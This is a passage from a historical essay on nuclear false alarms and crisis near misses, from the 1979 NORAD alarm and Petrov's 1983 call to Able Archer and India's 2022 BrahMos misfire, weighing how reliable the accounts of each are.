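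The sensors, however, showed no missiles. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded a top secret memo in which Brown explained the alarm to Carter. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies within 60 seconds, because they received some data directly from the sensors. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but working radars detected none. Brown wrote that the conference had judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack.

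Ten fighters took off to defend against bombers, and the president's command aircraft took off without him. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown wanted to show that the system had worked, but he is still the better source on this point. He wrote within two weeks of the event, and a false statement to the president about the whole bomber force would have been easy to expose.

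The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, learned of the alarm from the American press or his intelligence services, and wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the reply insulting. He told his superiors that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

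Shulman had a point. Brown assured Carter that the alarm could not recur, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning. But NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test system, and officials had refused the request for lack of funds. In March 1980, NORAD's commander admitted that tests could not reproduce the exact failure and that he did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

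### A 46-cent chip

At 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles on their way from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty officer called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The officer still sent the bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared and the crews shut the engines down. The display then showed land-based missiles, and soon afterwards the Pentagon's display showed missiles from submarines.

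Hart and Goldwater traced the problem to a device that prepared NORAD's messages to the other command posts. NORAD sent these messages continuously to check that the lines were open. They had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip, which cost 46 cents, replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, turning routine test messages into warnings of attack. NORAD's staff had no display showing what they were sending.

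The fault was recognizable because the numbers followed no sensible pattern, the command posts were all seeing different attacks, and the sensors again showed nothing. Hart and Goldwater report that staff at all the posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference still led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off, after NORAD had already confirmed that nothing was happening.

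NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration as on June 3 to find the fault. The fault recurred on the afternoon of June 6, and because the other posts were still receiving the messages, bomber crews started their engines for the second time in a week. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that this time officers did not call a threat assessment conference and the president's command aircraft did not move.

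NORAD changed the format of its test messages, added error checks and installed a display of what it was sending. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also issued new procedures that month for confirming a threat before moving forces. Brown reported in July that nobody had been able to make the chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

The best-known story about these alarms comes from a memoir by Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary. Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski with a call at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

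Gates placed this call in November 1979. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *Too Close for Comfort*, a report for the London research institute Chatham House, place it in June 1980 and give the first figure as 220. June is more likely. A chip that turns zeros into 2s could easily produce 220 or 2,200, whereas the November display showed 1,400 missiles. The June alarm also came in the middle of the night, and Odom is known to have listened to that conference. (He called it "eerie".)

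If the story is true, the alarm was one phone call away from reaching the president, even though nobody had convened a missile attack conference. Brown wrote that the right people in the command centers had recognized the false indication within two or three minutes. Brzezinski, who was to advise the president, heard about it secondhand and seems to have been among the last to know. For a launch to happen, Carter would still have had to believe the warning and give the order while no sensor showed an attack.

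Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in no way" had the United States been close to nuclear war on June 3 and 6. That seems right for those two days, but Scott Sagan, a political scientist quoted by the National Security Archive, objects that the result could have been worse if the error had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. His concern is realistic, because real Soviet missiles had caused a threat assessment conference less than three months before the chip failed. If the two events had happened on the same night, officers could not have used blank sensor displays as evidence that the computer was wrong. They would probably still have noticed the difference between two or four missiles and 2,200, but they would have needed longer to be sure.

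American precautions could also have alarmed the Soviet Union. Journalists asked the Pentagon what would happen if Soviet duty officers saw the American alert and responded with one of their own. An official could not rule out a chain reaction of alerts, and could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

### False alarms in Moscow

Almost two years before the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet military had one much like it. Podvig relates that on January 13, 1978, the commander of a warning radar unit in the Soviet Far East wanted to demonstrate the system to a visiting senior Communist Party official. He ran its combat computer in training mode without telling headquarters. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command center, including that of the General Staff. The early-warning army canceled the alarm about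 seven minutes before the missiles would have landed. In March 1979, operators used the path of an American missile to calibrate the system, which treated it as a real attack.

Both alarms got about as far as they could without involving the country's leaders, but no one started the procedure for retaliation. Seven minutes would have been close for a country planning to launch on warning, because the decision would already have been due, but a country that expected to wait for explosions on its territory had no such deadline.

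A different malfunction in the mid-1970s sent about 30 missile command centers an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed. The others realized the order was a mistake and ignored standard procedure, which was sensible in this case but would have been a serious problem if the order had been real.

### Petrov's alarm

On the night of September 26, 1983, a computer at Serpukhov-15, the command center for the Soviet warning satellites, reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more, five in all according to Lewis and colleagues. The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But the operators could also see the satellite's picture, which showed no missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported that the alarm was false.

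Petrov later gave several reasons for doubting the alarm. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely even in such a tense year, and that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with so few missiles. He also knew that the satellite system, in service for only nine months, was prone to errors. An official commission reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting conditions.

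Petrov is often said to have prevented a nuclear war. Lewis and colleagues use the case to support their view that individual judgment, often against protocol, has "saved the day" on several occasions. They say that Petrov was supposed to pass on the warning at once, and that Soviet leaders would have had only eight to ten minutes to retaliate. But they acknowledge that someone higher up might have reached the same conclusion as Petrov.

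Podvig goes much further. He thinks the chance of a catastrophe was extremely small, for three reasons.

First, Petrov was not the only barrier. The alarm seems to have gone automatically to the General Staff, so he could not have held it back. He added an assessment, but Podvig thinks the higher command centers would probably have recognized the alarm as false without it. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and the people there knew the system was unreliable.

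Second, Podvig has found no evidence that the General Staff was considering any action. This is his weakest argument, because so few Soviet documents are available that a serious discussion could easily have left no trace. The military also took this alarm more seriously than others, and its commission reported to the defense minister.

Third, even if the leaders had believed the warning, they would at most have issued the preliminary command and waited for explosions. This is a strong argument, but it assumes they would have followed the normal procedure. Podvig notes that the system technically allowed a launch based on warning alone. He thinks Soviet leaders would have considered that extremely risky, and they had little need to hurry. One Soviet document suggests that planners expected only about 15 percent of their mobile missile launchers to survive an attack, but thought these could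 still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

Podvig is probably right that Petrov did not single-handedly save the world, but Petrov did make the right call on a confusing night. If he had confirmed the attack, officers above him would have had to overrule the people who knew the satellites best. The alarm also came only weeks before the NATO exercise Able Archer, when it would have been dangerous to have a preliminary command in force.

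### The Norwegian rocket

On January 25, 1995, scientists in northern Norway launched a rocket to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than earlier rockets from the same site and climbed to about 930 miles. A Russian radar on the Kola Peninsula detected it. According to Lewis and colleagues, the rocket looked very much like a Trident missile from an American submarine.

Norway had sent Russia and other neighbors a letter about the launch five weeks earlier. The letter gave the area where the rocket was likely to land and a range of possible dates, because the launch depended on the weather. The alarm most likely occurred because nobody passed this information on to the radar operators.

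Accounts differ on what happened in Moscow. Lewis and colleagues write that aides brought President Boris Yeltsin his nuclear suitcase within minutes, and that he then spent several minutes on the phone with the chief of the General Staff, following the rocket until they could see that it would land outside Russia. If so, this alarm went further than any other known one, because it reached the person who could authorize a launch.

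Podvig doubts that it did. The story comes from Yeltsin, who announced the next day that he had used the terminal. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the matter has confirmed this, and there is some evidence that, on the day after the launch, officials showed Yeltsin how the terminal worked. One of Podvig's sources is the record of a 2015 workshop by Benoît Pelopidas, who also co-wrote the Chatham House report. The first Russian news reports were unreliable too. The Interfax agency said Russian defenses had shot the rocket down, although the region had no such defenses, and withdrew the story about an hour later.

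Yeltsin may have had a political reason to appear in command, but that is speculation. Even if he used the terminal, no account suggests that he issued the preliminary command. The radar had detected a real rocket, so officers could not dismiss the alarm as a computer fault. They resolved it by working out where the rocket was going.

### The value of an unreliable warning

The poor quality of Soviet equipment partly protected officers from being misled by false alarms. They expected malfunctions, so they tended to treat a strange signal as one. A simple calculation shows why this was reasonable. If the chance of a real attack on a given night is *p*, the chance of a false alarm is *q*, and the system never misses a real attack, then the chance that an alarm is real is roughly *p*/(*p* + *q*). The figures below are invented.

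| Situation | Chance of a real attack that night | Chance of a false alarm that night | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable system, peacetime | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Reliable system, peacetime | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 11 |
| Unreliable system, crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 11 |

The unreliable system gives three or four false alarms a year, and in peacetime an officer can safely disbelieve all of them. The reliable system gives only one false alarm in more than 270 years, but that alarm would be about 900 times as believable. If the chance that leaders act on an alarm rose in proportion to how believable it was, improving the system would hardly reduce the danger. Leaders' responses probably aren't that proportional, and a good system can also help them recognize errors, as it did in 1979. Even so, the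 number of false alarms is a poor measure of the risk they pose.

The last row, by contrast, shows that operators with an unreliable system are protected mainly by their belief that an attack is unlikely. That belief weakens in a crisis, while false alarms continue at the same rate. More frequent alarms also make it more likely that one will occur during a crisis.

A country that distrusts its warning system may also ignore a real attack. After June 1980, Hart and Goldwater asked whether controllers could have handled a real attack that began while false data was coming in. The Soviet solution was to make sure that some missiles and command posts would survive an attack, so that leaders did not have to trust the warning. That reduced the danger from false alarms, but it required reserve posts that might be able to launch after losing contact with the country's leaders.

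### Russia's new doctrine

These protections will be weaker if Russia now intends to act on warning alone, as its doctrine allows. The doctrine's June 2020 clause on ballistic missiles does not explicitly require the attack to be nuclear, and neither does the November 2024 addition on aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the text implies that the attack would have to threaten Russia's sovereignty or territory, but he considers the text vague on this point, most likely on purpose.

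The 2024 addition matters because a large conventional air raid could fit its description. The warning system might report such a raid correctly, but leaders could misinterpret it. Podvig is sure that Russia can detect ballistic missiles heading for its territory, but says only that it "may have" the ability to detect a massive air attack. If he is right to be cautious, Russia has extended its doctrine to a kind of warning that may be less reliable than its warning of ballistic missiles.

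Podvig thinks that Russia's original reasons for waiting still hold but that political conditions have changed. Soviet and Russian officers could dismiss false alarms partly because they expected a nuclear war only after a long crisis or a conventional war. Podvig wrote in early 2025 that hostility between Russia and the United States was more intense than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis, and that the war in Ukraine had introduced almost every factor that makes accidents more likely. Some evidence suggests that this has made both sides more careful in judging what they see. But an officer on duty today would find it harder than Petrov did to argue that an attack made no sense.

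## Near misses in crises and mistaken launches

In a crisis, officers find a false alarm easier to believe, and crews waiting beside loaded weapons can carry out a mistaken order within minutes. Submarines and aircraft move close to the enemy, sometimes with nuclear weapons on board and no reliable contact with their commanders. Each side's precautions also look to the other like preparations for an attack.

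A few days of crisis can carry more risk than decades of ordinary tension. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 lasted 13 days, counting from when President John F. Kennedy learned of the Soviet missile bases. If the risk of war on each of those days was 1,000 times the normal risk (an invented figure), the crisis carried as much risk as about 35 years of ordinary tension.

The four best-known near misses of the Cuban missile crisis happened in its last few days, October 25 to 28, 1962. By then the US Navy was blockading Cuba, Strategic Air Command was at DEFCON 2, and most other American forces were at DEFCON 3. The DEFCON alert scale runs from 5 in peacetime to 1 when nuclear war is imminent.

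### Submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines had left for Cuba on October 1, each with one nuclear torpedo. The American ships hunting them did not know about the torpedoes, as Burr and Blanton point out in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002). The Navy planned to signal submarines to surface by dropping practice depth charges. Washington had sent Moscow a notice explaining the signal, but the submarine commanders apparently never received it. The crews were already enduring extreme temperatures and failing equipment, according to testimony published by the National Security Archive (2012).

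On the evening of October 27, one of the submarines, B-59, had to surface because its batteries were exhausted. American deck logs record the practice depth charges and the surfacing, but the rest of the story comes from people's memories.

Captain Valentin Savitsky climbed to the conning tower with Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff. Arkhipov's only known public account is a talk he gave in Moscow in 1997, which the National Security Archive has translated. He described aircraft passing 20 to 30 meters overhead, powerful searchlights, destroyers cutting in front of the submarine and more than 300 rounds of cannon fire. He said Savitsky was blinded and "could not even understand what was happening". According to Arkhipov, the captain could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and nobody would then have asked whether the aircraft had been firing at the submarine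 or past it. He presented this only as a possibility, and did not mention a nuclear torpedo or his own part in the events.

Others say that Savitsky did give the order. Ryurik Ketov told the archive in 2012 that Savitsky thought war had begun, ordered a dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky couldn't get down the narrow stairway because a signaling officer and his equipment blocked it. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling rather than attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

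Vadim Orlov, who ran B-59's radio intercept team, had already told the story to a journalist, who published it in 1995. In Orlov's best-known version, Savitsky gives the order underwater, while the depth charges are going off, and the submarine surfaces afterwards. Two other crew members also say Savitsky called for the torpedo. But none of these three witnessed the exchange on the tower, and Ketov commanded a different submarine.

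Arkhipov had reason to say as little as possible because he thought the 1995 article was part of a plot to "denigrate and defame" Soviet commanders. The submarine commanders' draft report of December 1962 also does not mention an incident on B-59, and the archive infers that the commanders wanted to keep it secret. That is plausible, but the report would look the same if Savitsky had never given the order.

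It is also unclear who could authorize firing the torpedo. Ketov's account contains no vote, although popular accounts often describe one in which only Arkhipov, of three officers, said no. Formally, firing required an order from Moscow, but the commanders later disagreed about what their superiors had told them in person. No known code or lock would have stopped a crew that had decided to fire. According to the archive, a commander certainly had the authority to use his weapons in a war. Much therefore depended on whether Savitsky believed a war had started, and he could not have checked while submerged.

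The story became famous in 2002, when Thomas Blanton, the archive's director, told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* overstated the risk when it reported that an attack by B-59 would almost certainly have led to an annihilating American retaliation. The order still had to reach the torpedo officer, the crew had to obey it, and Kennedy would have had to answer a nuclear attack on ships at sea by attacking the Soviet Union. All of this could have happened on such a tense day, but none of it was certain. Arkhipov probably did stop his captain from making a terrible mistake, though the evidence is secondhand.

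### The interceptors at Volk Field

Around midnight on October 25, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw someone climbing the fence, reportedly shot at the intruder and raised the alarm. The intruder was a bear. The alarm also warned other bases in the region of possible sabotage. In Racket's *The Duluth, Minnesota, Bear That Could’ve Started Nuclear War*, Scott Sagan explains that a wiring mistake at Volk Field in Wisconsin set off the alarm that meant a Soviet attack had begun. Pilots ran to their F-106 interceptors, which carried nuclear weapons for use against bombers, and started the engines. A commander telephoned Duluth to check, then drove onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop the pilots.

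The pilots had good reason to believe the alarm, because their superiors had told them that there would be no more practice alerts. MeatEater's *The Bear That Almost Caused WWIII* reports that one of them, Dan Barry, told a local newspaper in 2009 that he almost expected to see incoming missiles. Barry's account is firsthand, but he gave it 47 years after the event. Details have also changed in the retelling. Beach (2014), a history blogger, corrects a version that put the intruder at the wrong airfield and called the interceptors bombers.

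MeatEater suggests that the Soviet Union might have noticed the airborne, nuclear-armed American aircraft. This is unlikely, since Wisconsin was far beyond the range of Soviet radar and the interceptors could not have reached the Soviet Union. The more realistic dangers were that an interceptor would crash with its weapon or that a pilot would mistake an American aircraft for a Soviet bomber, so the Volk Field incident came much closer to a nuclear weapons accident than to a nuclear war.

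### The U-2 over Siberia

On October 27, a few hours before B-59 surfaced, an American U-2 spy plane flew into Soviet airspace by mistake. Its pilot, Charles Maultsby, had been collecting air samples near the North Pole to look for debris from Soviet nuclear tests. He was navigating by the stars, but the northern lights made them hard to see, and he ended up over the Chukotka peninsula in the far east of Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American F-102s took off from Alaska to protect him. Because of the alert, the F-102s were carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles. Maultsby ran out of fuel, but he glided back to Alaska and landed safely.

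The fighters never met. If they had, an American pilot could have come under Soviet attack while carrying nuclear missiles that he was physically able to fire alone. Soviet leaders could also have mistaken the U-2 for a bomber or a last reconnaissance flight before an attack. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, warned Kennedy in a letter the next day that such a mistake might push his country to "a fateful step".

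This incident has the best evidence of the four. Both governments knew about the flight at the time, and Kennedy expressed regret in his reply to Khrushchev's complaint. Khrushchev was trying to end the crisis by then and had good reason to treat the flight as a mistake, but he might have reacted differently if he had been expecting an invasion of Cuba that afternoon.

### The disputed launch order on Okinawa

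John Bordne was an airman with a crew that operated Mace nuclear cruise missiles on the Japanese island of Okinawa, then under American control. In *The Okinawa missiles of October* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2015; reposted by World Beyond War), he says that his crew received an order to launch in the early hours of October 28. A routine radio broadcast to all eight crews on the island contained a code. The launch officer, Captain William Bassett, compared it with the codes he held, and everything matched. Bordne says Bassett was still suspicious and delayed the launch until a new order canceled it.

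The Bulletin added the caveat "if borne out as true". Some other veterans support Bordne's account in *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa*, but more have denied it. A reporter for the military newspaper *Stars and Stripes* writes on the website of TAC Missileers (2015), an association of former missile crews, that veterans of a missile squadron on Okinawa in 1962 had told him Bordne's claims were false.

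The most detailed rebuttal is in Mindling's *Near Nuclear Launch* (2025). Mindling maintained Mace missiles in Germany and left Bordne's story out of a 2008 book because he could not corroborate it. He asked veterans at a reunion, including some from Okinawa, and none had heard of it. He also consulted Carlo Croce, a former launch officer on the island, who contradicted three details of Bordne's account. Croce said that the crews had no launch keys, received no codes in the middle of a shift and did not know their targets.

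These objections are not conclusive. Croce arrived in 1965, so the procedures could have changed, and Mindling was never stationed on Okinawa. He thinks something unusual may have happened that night and that Bordne's memory exaggerated it. He also points out that the missiles were on quick-reaction alert at every DEFCON level, so a mistaken order would have been dangerous even without a crisis.

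Nobody has produced a record of the order or explained how a launch order with correct codes could go out to eight crews by mistake, and this is the biggest problem with the account. If it happened, the incident would be the most serious near miss in the history of nuclear weapons, but the evidence is too weak to count it as one. Mindling recommended a thorough search of Air Force records, which could still settle whether it did.

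### Able Archer 83

Able Archer was an annual NATO command-post exercise in which headquarters staff practiced the decisions and messages involved in using nuclear weapons, without moving troops. According to Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the script for November 1983 began with a Soviet invasion of West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO would answer with chemical weapons and then with nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe. The part that simulated nuclear war ran from November 7 to 11.

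It came at a tense time. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and Petrov's false alarm had come later that month. In October the United States had invaded Grenada, and new American nuclear missiles were about to arrive in West Germany.

*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) lists features of that autumn's exercises that could have looked like real preparations. American aircraft flew 19,000 soldiers to Europe in radio silence, commands shifted to alternate war headquarters, and some aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Miles reports that American officials kept President Ronald Reagan, Vice President George H. W. Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of Able Archer to show that it was only a rehearsal.

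Soviet forces did react. The best source is a letter by Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe. In *End of Tour Report Addendum*, Perroots (1989) writes that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert on November 2. Each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If the order applied across East Germany, it covered at least 108 aircraft. One squadron asked to leave off its jamming equipment because of a weight and balance problem, which suggested to American analysts that it was loading real weapons it had never carried before.

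On November 5, Perroots told his commander that this was unusual, but not enough to justify putting American aircraft on real alert. A report in December showed that the Soviet 4th Air Army had also gone on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He later wrote that he was "uncertain what advice" he would have given if he had known this at the time.

### Was the war scare real?

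Perroots's letter led to an investigation by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers with access to secret files. The board reported in 1990 that the United States may have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It believed that some Soviet forces had been preparing to preempt or counterattack a NATO strike. A 1984 American intelligence estimate had concluded that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA admitted intelligence failures and the possibility of "serious escalatory consequences" in its response to Perroots.

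Miles thinks the board was wrong, and has better evidence about what the Soviet side knew. East German officers knew the script before the exercise began. Czechoslovak military intelligence gave Able Archer little more than a page in its report. The Soviet military listened to NATO's nuclear communications and believed it would recognize a real order to fire.

The war scare story also depends heavily on Project RYaN, the KGB's effort to detect a surprise attack from signs such as full parking lots at government offices and museums evacuating their collections. Miles shows that RYaN was still largely a research project in 1983. Its final list of 292 indicators was not ready until 1986, so Soviet leaders would hardly have started a war because of it three years earlier.

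Soviet leaders also did not behave as if they expected an attack. The Politburo held an emergency meeting after the airliner was shot down, but at its first meeting after Able Archer it discussed only domestic matters. The Soviet alert ended on November 9, the day the exercise script reached the use of nuclear weapons. This timing is Miles's most convincing point, because anyone who thought the exercise was cover for an attack would have been most afraid then.

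Miles is less convincing when he argues that claims of a near nuclear war depend, directly or indirectly, on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain. Gordievsky was the main source of evidence for the KGB's fears, but Perroots notes that Gordievsky knew nothing about the military alert. The evidence for the alert came from American intelligence. The US government released the fuller text of Perroots's letter only in 2021, a year after Miles's article.

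Miles accepts that some forces went on alert, but sees this as a normal response to a large exercise. Moscow may have seen it that way too, but his explanation is less reassuring about the air bases, where crews were arming aircraft while American intelligence knew only part of what they were doing. Gordievsky also reported that analysts in Moscow expected an attack to start from a NATO alert level called State Orange, which the exercise was simulating.

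This evidence makes it very unlikely that Soviet leaders were about to strike first. The danger was that Perroots's commander would raise the American alert, Soviet officers would take this as confirmation of an attack, and the two sides would keep reacting to each other. Perroots prevented the first step, although he did not know how dangerous it could have been. Able Archer nearly led to a dangerous round of alerts, but it was not as close to nuclear war as popular accounts suggest.

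### India's missile in Pakistan

The supersonic missile that India accidentally fired into Pakistan on March 9, 2022, was a BrahMos cruise missile, and it crashed near the town of Mian Channu. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022), Pakistan tracked it for less than seven minutes, more than half of that inside its own airspace. The missile carried no live warhead and damaged some property, but hurt nobody. (A Soviet missile had gone astray and landed in China in 1986, so this was not the first accident of its kind between nuclear powers.)

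India handled the aftermath badly. It did not use the military hotline to warn Pakistan, and it made no public statement for two days. Its first explanation, quoted in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022), was a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. Officials soon blamed human error instead. The Federation of American Scientists points out that India had just agreed to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for $375 million, which gave it a financial reason to blame human error.

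In August 2022 the Indian Air Force dismissed three officers for not following standard procedures (DW, *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap*, 2022). It later told a court that the crew had left the BrahMos missile's combat connectors attached to a junction box (Editorji, *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan*, 2024). One of the three, Abhinav Sharma, is contesting his dismissal and says the Air Force's account is misleading and conceals material facts (The Week, *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan*, 2024).

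Some Pakistanis do not believe the launch was an accident. The Express Tribune's *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan* argues that India was testing Pakistan's reactions, and quotes Khalid Kidwai, who used to run the body that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, as saying that "the launch was no accident". There is no direct evidence for this, and India would have been taking a huge risk to learn very little. But Kidwai's belief matters because he might have been advising the government during the next crisis.

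Pakistan may have come close to firing back. Bloomberg News' *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) reports, citing anonymous sources, that Pakistan prepared to launch a similar missile but held off because an initial assessment suggested that something was wrong. Pakistani officials said publicly only that they had taken whatever tactical actions were necessary. The Indian government's lawyer later told a court that the launch could have led to war, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

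A war would not necessarily have become nuclear. American intelligence lists the BrahMos as a conventional missile, and Bloomberg reports that India keeps its nuclear warheads separate from its missiles in peacetime. The Federation of American Scientists is less sure that the warheads are kept separate, because India has begun to store some missiles in sealed tubes that can hold them with their warheads attached. But the Express Tribune calls the BrahMos nuclear-capable. A Pakistani officer who believed that could not assume that an incoming missile was conventional, and would have very little time to find out. Scientific American puts the flight time from India to Pakistan's capital or nuclear bases at five to ten minutes, far less than between the United States and Russia.

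The 2022 accident happened in peacetime, when Pakistan had time to wait for an explanation. In May 2025 the two countries fought for four days, and India fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases on purpose. If an Indian crew had launched one by mistake that week, Pakistan would have had no reason to think it was an accident.

### Which of these were near misses?

A crisis story should meet three conditions before it counts as a near miss. The crisis must have had a plausible next step toward a nuclear explosion or a war. Some person, rule or piece of luck must have prevented that step. And there should be evidence from the time, because memories of a crisis tend to become more dramatic as people retell them. Torigian (2021), reviewing Miles's article in *H-Diplo Article Review 1024*, points out that many of the most famous Cold War anecdotes are not accurate.

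| Event | Plausible next step | What prevented it | Evidence from the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-59, 1962 | A nuclear torpedo fired at American ships | Arkhipov, according to later accounts | Good for the encounter, none for the order |
| Volk Field, 1962 | Takeoff of nuclear-armed interceptors | A phone call and a car on the runway | Little; mostly later recollections |
| U-2, 1962 | A fight between Soviet and nuclear-armed American fighters | The fighters did not meet | Good, including letters between the leaders |
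| Okinawa, 1962 | Launch of nuclear cruise missiles | Bassett, according to Bordne | None known |
| Able Archer, 1983 | A matching American alert | Perroots's advice | Good for the Soviet alert, poor for the intentions behind it |
| Indian missile, 2022 | A Pakistani conventional strike | Doubts about the launch, according to anonymous sources | Good for the launch, weak for the planned strike |

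The third condition can count against real near misses, because the people involved often have reasons to leave no record. If Savitsky did call for the torpedo, his fellow commanders kept it out of their report, and the public heard nothing for more than 30 years. B-59 therefore belongs on the list with a warning about the evidence, but Okinawa should stay off it for now because the men who served there disagree about whether there was an order at all.

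## Good control or good luck

People who agree about what happened in a near miss, including officials who were in charge of the weapons, can still disagree about why it did not lead to a nuclear explosion or a war. Elise Rowan, in a chapter of *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (Ahn, Davydov and colleagues, 2015), quotes a former Air Force chief of staff who thought the possibility of an unauthorized missile launch was "as close to zero as anything I can imagine". She also notes that two former defense secretaries, Robert McNamara and William Perry, partly credited luck for the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. They could all be right, because unauthorized launch is only one of the dangers the secretaries were talking about.

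### The argument for good control

The optimistic argument has four premises:

1. People and machines have made many errors with nuclear weapons.
2. Someone or something caught each error before it caused a nuclear explosion or a war.
3. This happened because engineers designed good safeguards and the people in charge were careful.
4. The safeguards and the care are still in place.

If all four are true, the risk is low and should stay low. Nobody disputes the first premise.

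In *“On the brink”—really?*, the French strategic analyst Bruno Tertrais (2017) reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents since 1945 and rejected the view that luck had prevented a catastrophe. He found that the people in charge had been responsible and prudent, with rare exceptions, and he rated the incidents from "not-so-close" to "very distant".

It helps that he looked at so many events, because a short list of the most frightening stories doesn't show how a typical incident ends. But if officials were prudent in 48 cases out of 49, the risk would depend almost entirely on the other one, so the "rare exceptions" need more attention than the general pattern.

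The historian Francis Gavin (2020) notes in *How Dangerous?* that nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945, even though eight more countries have built them and nuclear-armed states have been involved in countless crises and even wars. He adds that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist, explains why this might be so in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with Scott Sagan. Waltz thinks leaders can avoid nuclear war without being especially clever or calm, as long as they are "sensitive to costs", because anyone can see that the costs would be catastrophic. He applies the same reasoning to accidents. A stray warhead could bring retaliation, so he expects governments to take good care of their weapons because they "have every incentive to do so". Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank,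 likewise argues that nuclear war is very unlikely because people expect it to be so terrible.

Waltz is probably right about the incentive, but it does not guarantee that an organization can be careful. In August 2007 the US Air Force had every reason to know where its warheads were, and it still flew six of them to Louisiana by mistake.

John Mueller, another political scientist, thinks people greatly exaggerate nuclear danger. *Notes on ‘Atomic Obsession’ (2009)*, a reader's commentary on Mueller's book, reproduces the book's summary of its claims. Mueller argues that nuclear weapons have had little effect on history and were not needed to prevent a third world war. In his view, they have spread slowly because most leaders who considered them found them dangerous, expensive and likely to annoy neighboring countries. He also argues that public fear has risen and fallen with political tension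 and has had little to do with the size of the arsenals. Mueller thinks this fear does harm, and claims that efforts to keep the bomb from "rogue states" have caused far more deaths than all nuclear explosions in history.

Most of this is about whether anyone would want to use a nuclear weapon. That matters for false alarms, because officers find a warning easier to dismiss if the enemy has no reason to attack, but it has much less bearing on whether a bomb will go off in a fire. The commentator agrees with much of the book but objects that it contains little about large-scale nuclear war. The commentator also worries that the apparently perfect safety record will eventually end, and points out that the Second World War came soon after the First, even though everyone had seen how destructive the First was.

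Waltz and Mueller are both optimists, but they disagree about the cause of the peace. Waltz thinks nuclear weapons frightened leaders into caution, while Mueller thinks the leaders had little wish for a major war anyway. This matters for the fourth premise, because we can't tell whether the cause of past safety is still in place unless we know what it was.

The second premise also has a weakness, because safeguards did not catch some errors in time. On October 28, 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, NORAD received a report that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. According to Sagan, officers discovered that the report was false only when no explosion occurred. A radar operator had put a test tape of a simulated attack into the system. No safeguard exposed the mistake before the missile was due, and it did no harm because nobody did anything drastic in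 those few minutes. People may have deliberately held back, or they may just have had too little time to act.

### The argument for luck

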